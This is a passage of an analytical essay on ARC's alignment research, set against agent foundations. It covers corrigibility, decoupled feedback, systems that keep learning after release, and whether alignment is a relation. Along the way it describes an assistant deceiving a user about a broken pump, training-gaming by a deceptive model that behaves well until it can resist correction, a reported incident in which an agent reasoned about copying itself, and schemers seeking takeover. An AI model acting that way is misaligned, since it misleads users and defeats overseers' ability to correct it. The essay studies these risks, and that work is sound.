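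Developers therefore have to choose whose judgement counts. According to Winer, the best current plans combine corrigibility and indirect normativity. Under corrigibility, the AI defers to what the person will decide later, including any decision to correct it. Under indirect normativity, it defers to its best guess about what an idealized version of that person would decide. If the water company's adviser defers to the managers' later decisions, it has a reason to influence those decisions. Deferring to idealized managers removes that reason, but nobody can consult them, so an adviser that guesses wrongly about what they would decide might overrule the real managers.

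Winer prefers a more modest form of indirect normativity. The AI follows its user's current preferences in helping her stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves questions she can't yet answer to her future self. He thinks this requires decoupled feedback, meaning the AI's actions can't influence the judgements used to score them.

For example, an assistant could repair a pump, which its user would rate 8 out of 10, or leave it broken and convince her that it works, which she would rate 9. If it maximizes her rating, it will deceive her. Suppose the score is instead the rating she would give after inspecting the pump without having heard from the assistant. The repair still gets 8 and the deception perhaps 1. But some influence is good. A user who has learned chemistry from her assistant will be a better judge of its later work, so a rule that removed all of its influence would also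 remove the benefit of teaching her. The developers would need a way to distinguish teaching from manipulation.

The shutdown problem in agent foundations is a small version of this. Researchers in that field would ask what preferences would make a capable system leave its overseers free to judge it. That question describes the difficulty well, but MIRI never found such preferences. ARC has done very little on its side, and Winer calls the question of what to align to the most neglected part of its agenda. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model towards either answer, but he expects nobody will be able to test this for years.

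### A system that keeps learning after release

ARC plans to build its explanation of a network during training, which works best if training ends. A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked whether the agenda extends to AIs whose weights keep changing as they learn during use.

The natural extension is to treat every later update as another step of training. The company would update the explanation along with the network, estimate the risk again, and release the update only if the estimate stayed low. Without this check, the risk from even very safe updates would add up. If one daily update in 10,000 introduced a serious fault, a system would have a 3.6% chance of acquiring one within a year. A company with 1,000 separately updated copies should expect about 36 to become faulty in that time, and the risk estimate made at release would not cover those faults.

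A harder problem is that what the system learns depends on the inputs it receives. Matolcsi pointed out that web searches already make a model's behavior hard to estimate, and a system that learned from the web for months would take in far more information. ARC could average over a described range of future inputs, but the description would have to allow for discoveries that nobody has made yet.

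A system can also learn without any update to its weights. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents developed new conventions within days by reading each other's messages. One convention was to set up a personal mailbox, and at least one agent reasoned explicitly about copying it. An explaining program that tracks training would not detect knowledge that spreads this way.

Agent foundations describes part of this problem well. The Löbian obstacle applies to an agent's own future versions as much as to its successors, and the system built to make diamond had to find its goal again when its model of the world changed. But MIRI's work on self-modification is about an agent that chooses its own changes, while gradient descent changes a network whether or not the network would choose those changes.

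The network might still influence the updates through its behaviour. Christiano calls this training-gaming, meaning that a model does whatever training is most likely to reinforce. If training never ends, a deceptive model can't wait for it to end, as the engineering assistant could, but it would have a reason to behave well until it could resist correction. Continued learning might therefore keep a weak system behaving well for longer, but it would not remove the danger from a strong one.

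### Whether ARC's method presupposes agents

Christiano says that the word "trying" would never appear in an estimator's output, which suggests that ARC doesn't need a theory of agency. In the comments on his post, he adds that ARC wants to learn separately what the world is like and then calculate how a given system would behave in it, rather than understand or shape how an agent generalizes. The five cases support him about the system under test, because an estimator would treat the grid model's habits and the deceptive model's strategy alike, as parts of a computation.

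ARC's researchers think about agents when they check their methods, although the methods themselves don't refer to agents. Christiano says they would test a method against an adversarial model that is trying to get a good score, and against a schemer that wants to take over. These tests require only a rough idea of what a clever opponent might do. A theory of agents would help mainly by suggesting opponents nobody had thought of.

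ARC's standard that an estimate should match what the model knows brings in something closer to agency. A scheming model has some idea of how likely its signal is, and developers would like to extract that probability. Matolcsi objects that the probability is in the model's reasoning when it plans, and that averaging over many inputs won't reveal it. He thinks this is the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge. To solve it, ARC has to define what it means for a model to believe something, but not what the model wants. For example, the predictor in the vault could know about a theft without having any goals.

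Defining a catastrophe involves agents more directly. Developers can define some catastrophes, such as a blackout or a death toll above 1,000, without mentioning agents, but they can't define a takeover that way. People have lost control of a system if it would carry on after they had decided to stop it. This definition depends on what people want and what would happen if they acted on it. It requires the people to be agents, but not the system.

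The same is true of "what the user would endorse". ARC could try to avoid a theory of the user by treating her as a computation too. The target might then be whether she would answer yes after receiving certain facts and thinking for a week. This is the kind of function Winer asks for, exact if impractical. But someone has to choose the facts, the length of time and the people she may talk to, and each choice depends on a view about which influences improve a person's judgement and which corrupt it. For the water company, someone has to choose between this year's managers and last year's.

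ARC can calculate an estimate without a theory of agency, but it needs at least a partial account of human agency to decide what to estimate. MIRI's theory of ideal reasoners does not provide one, because users have limited time, their wishes change, and other people can persuade them.

### The objection that alignment is a relation

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* doubts that a network's computation contains what ARC needs. The commenter argues that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant, the circumstances and the results. A system that follows an instruction literally may be helpful, negligent or manipulative, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. Similarly, to judge whether an employee did what a manager intended, one has to know what the request was for, whether the manager was mistaken, what rules applied,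 whom the action affected, and whether the employee could have asked.

According to the commenter, even a complete explanation of a network would not show which details matter for alignment, because people can simplify the same computation in endless valid ways, for example to predict its outputs or to recover the algorithm the network learned. The commenter accepts that explanations could give strong assurance on narrow questions, such as whether a system read data it should not have or did something irreversible without confirmation. But the commenter thinks developers can make such questions precise only by leaving out much of what people care about.

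The best answer is that ARC can assess alignment by considering the network together with a scoring function and a description of the inputs, rather than by looking for it in the weights alone. Similarly, you need the shapes of both a key and a lock to work out whether they fit. The scoring function and the description have to express what people meant and the circumstances they were in. This answers the claim that explanations of a network are beside the point, but writing the scoring function is still difficult, and ARC has not shown that anyone can write one that covers the manager's intentions.

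Another reader asked Christiano what ensures that the intended meaning survives when ARC turns an explanation into a training score. Christiano replied that ARC is currently working on computations, where it can define the meaning precisely, and will next turn to things people can observe, for which he thinks definitions are still straightforward. He said the hard part is referring to things that nobody observes directly. He wants to say that the presence of a diamond is whatever property causes certain patterns in what people observe, but he admits that this is far from a complete account. The reader replied that a mechanism labelled "diamond" might track real diamonds, pictures of diamonds, or the habits of the people who labelled the data.

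ARC can also reply that its main target is narrower than everything a manager might mean. Christiano's method started from egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists correction. People who disagree about good service would still agree that a coup or a blackout is a disaster, so a rough scoring function may be enough to prevent one. The objection is therefore weak for the grid model but much stronger for the water company's adviser, because in that case people later change their minds about whether anything went wrong.

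| Case | What ARC would estimate | What an agent theorist would ask | What ARC's estimate leaves out | What agent theory leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many habits, no goal | How often the habits combine to cause harm | Whether the habits will turn into a lasting goal | Goals that later training may produce | Harm from a system that has no goal |
| Trains its successor | The chance of a catastrophe by way of the next model | When trust in a successor is justified | Tampering with the explanation itself | Honest mistakes, and how often they happen |
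| Many agents together | How often the whole group does harm | Whether copies will cooperate, and why | Why the group holds together | Agents that are similar but not identical |
| Changes its overseers' judgement | What an investigation would find | What would make a system leave its overseers free to judge | Investigators whose standards have changed | How to train such a system |
| Keeps learning after release | The risk after each update | Whether its aims survive what it learns | Knowledge gained without any update | Changes that the system did not choose |
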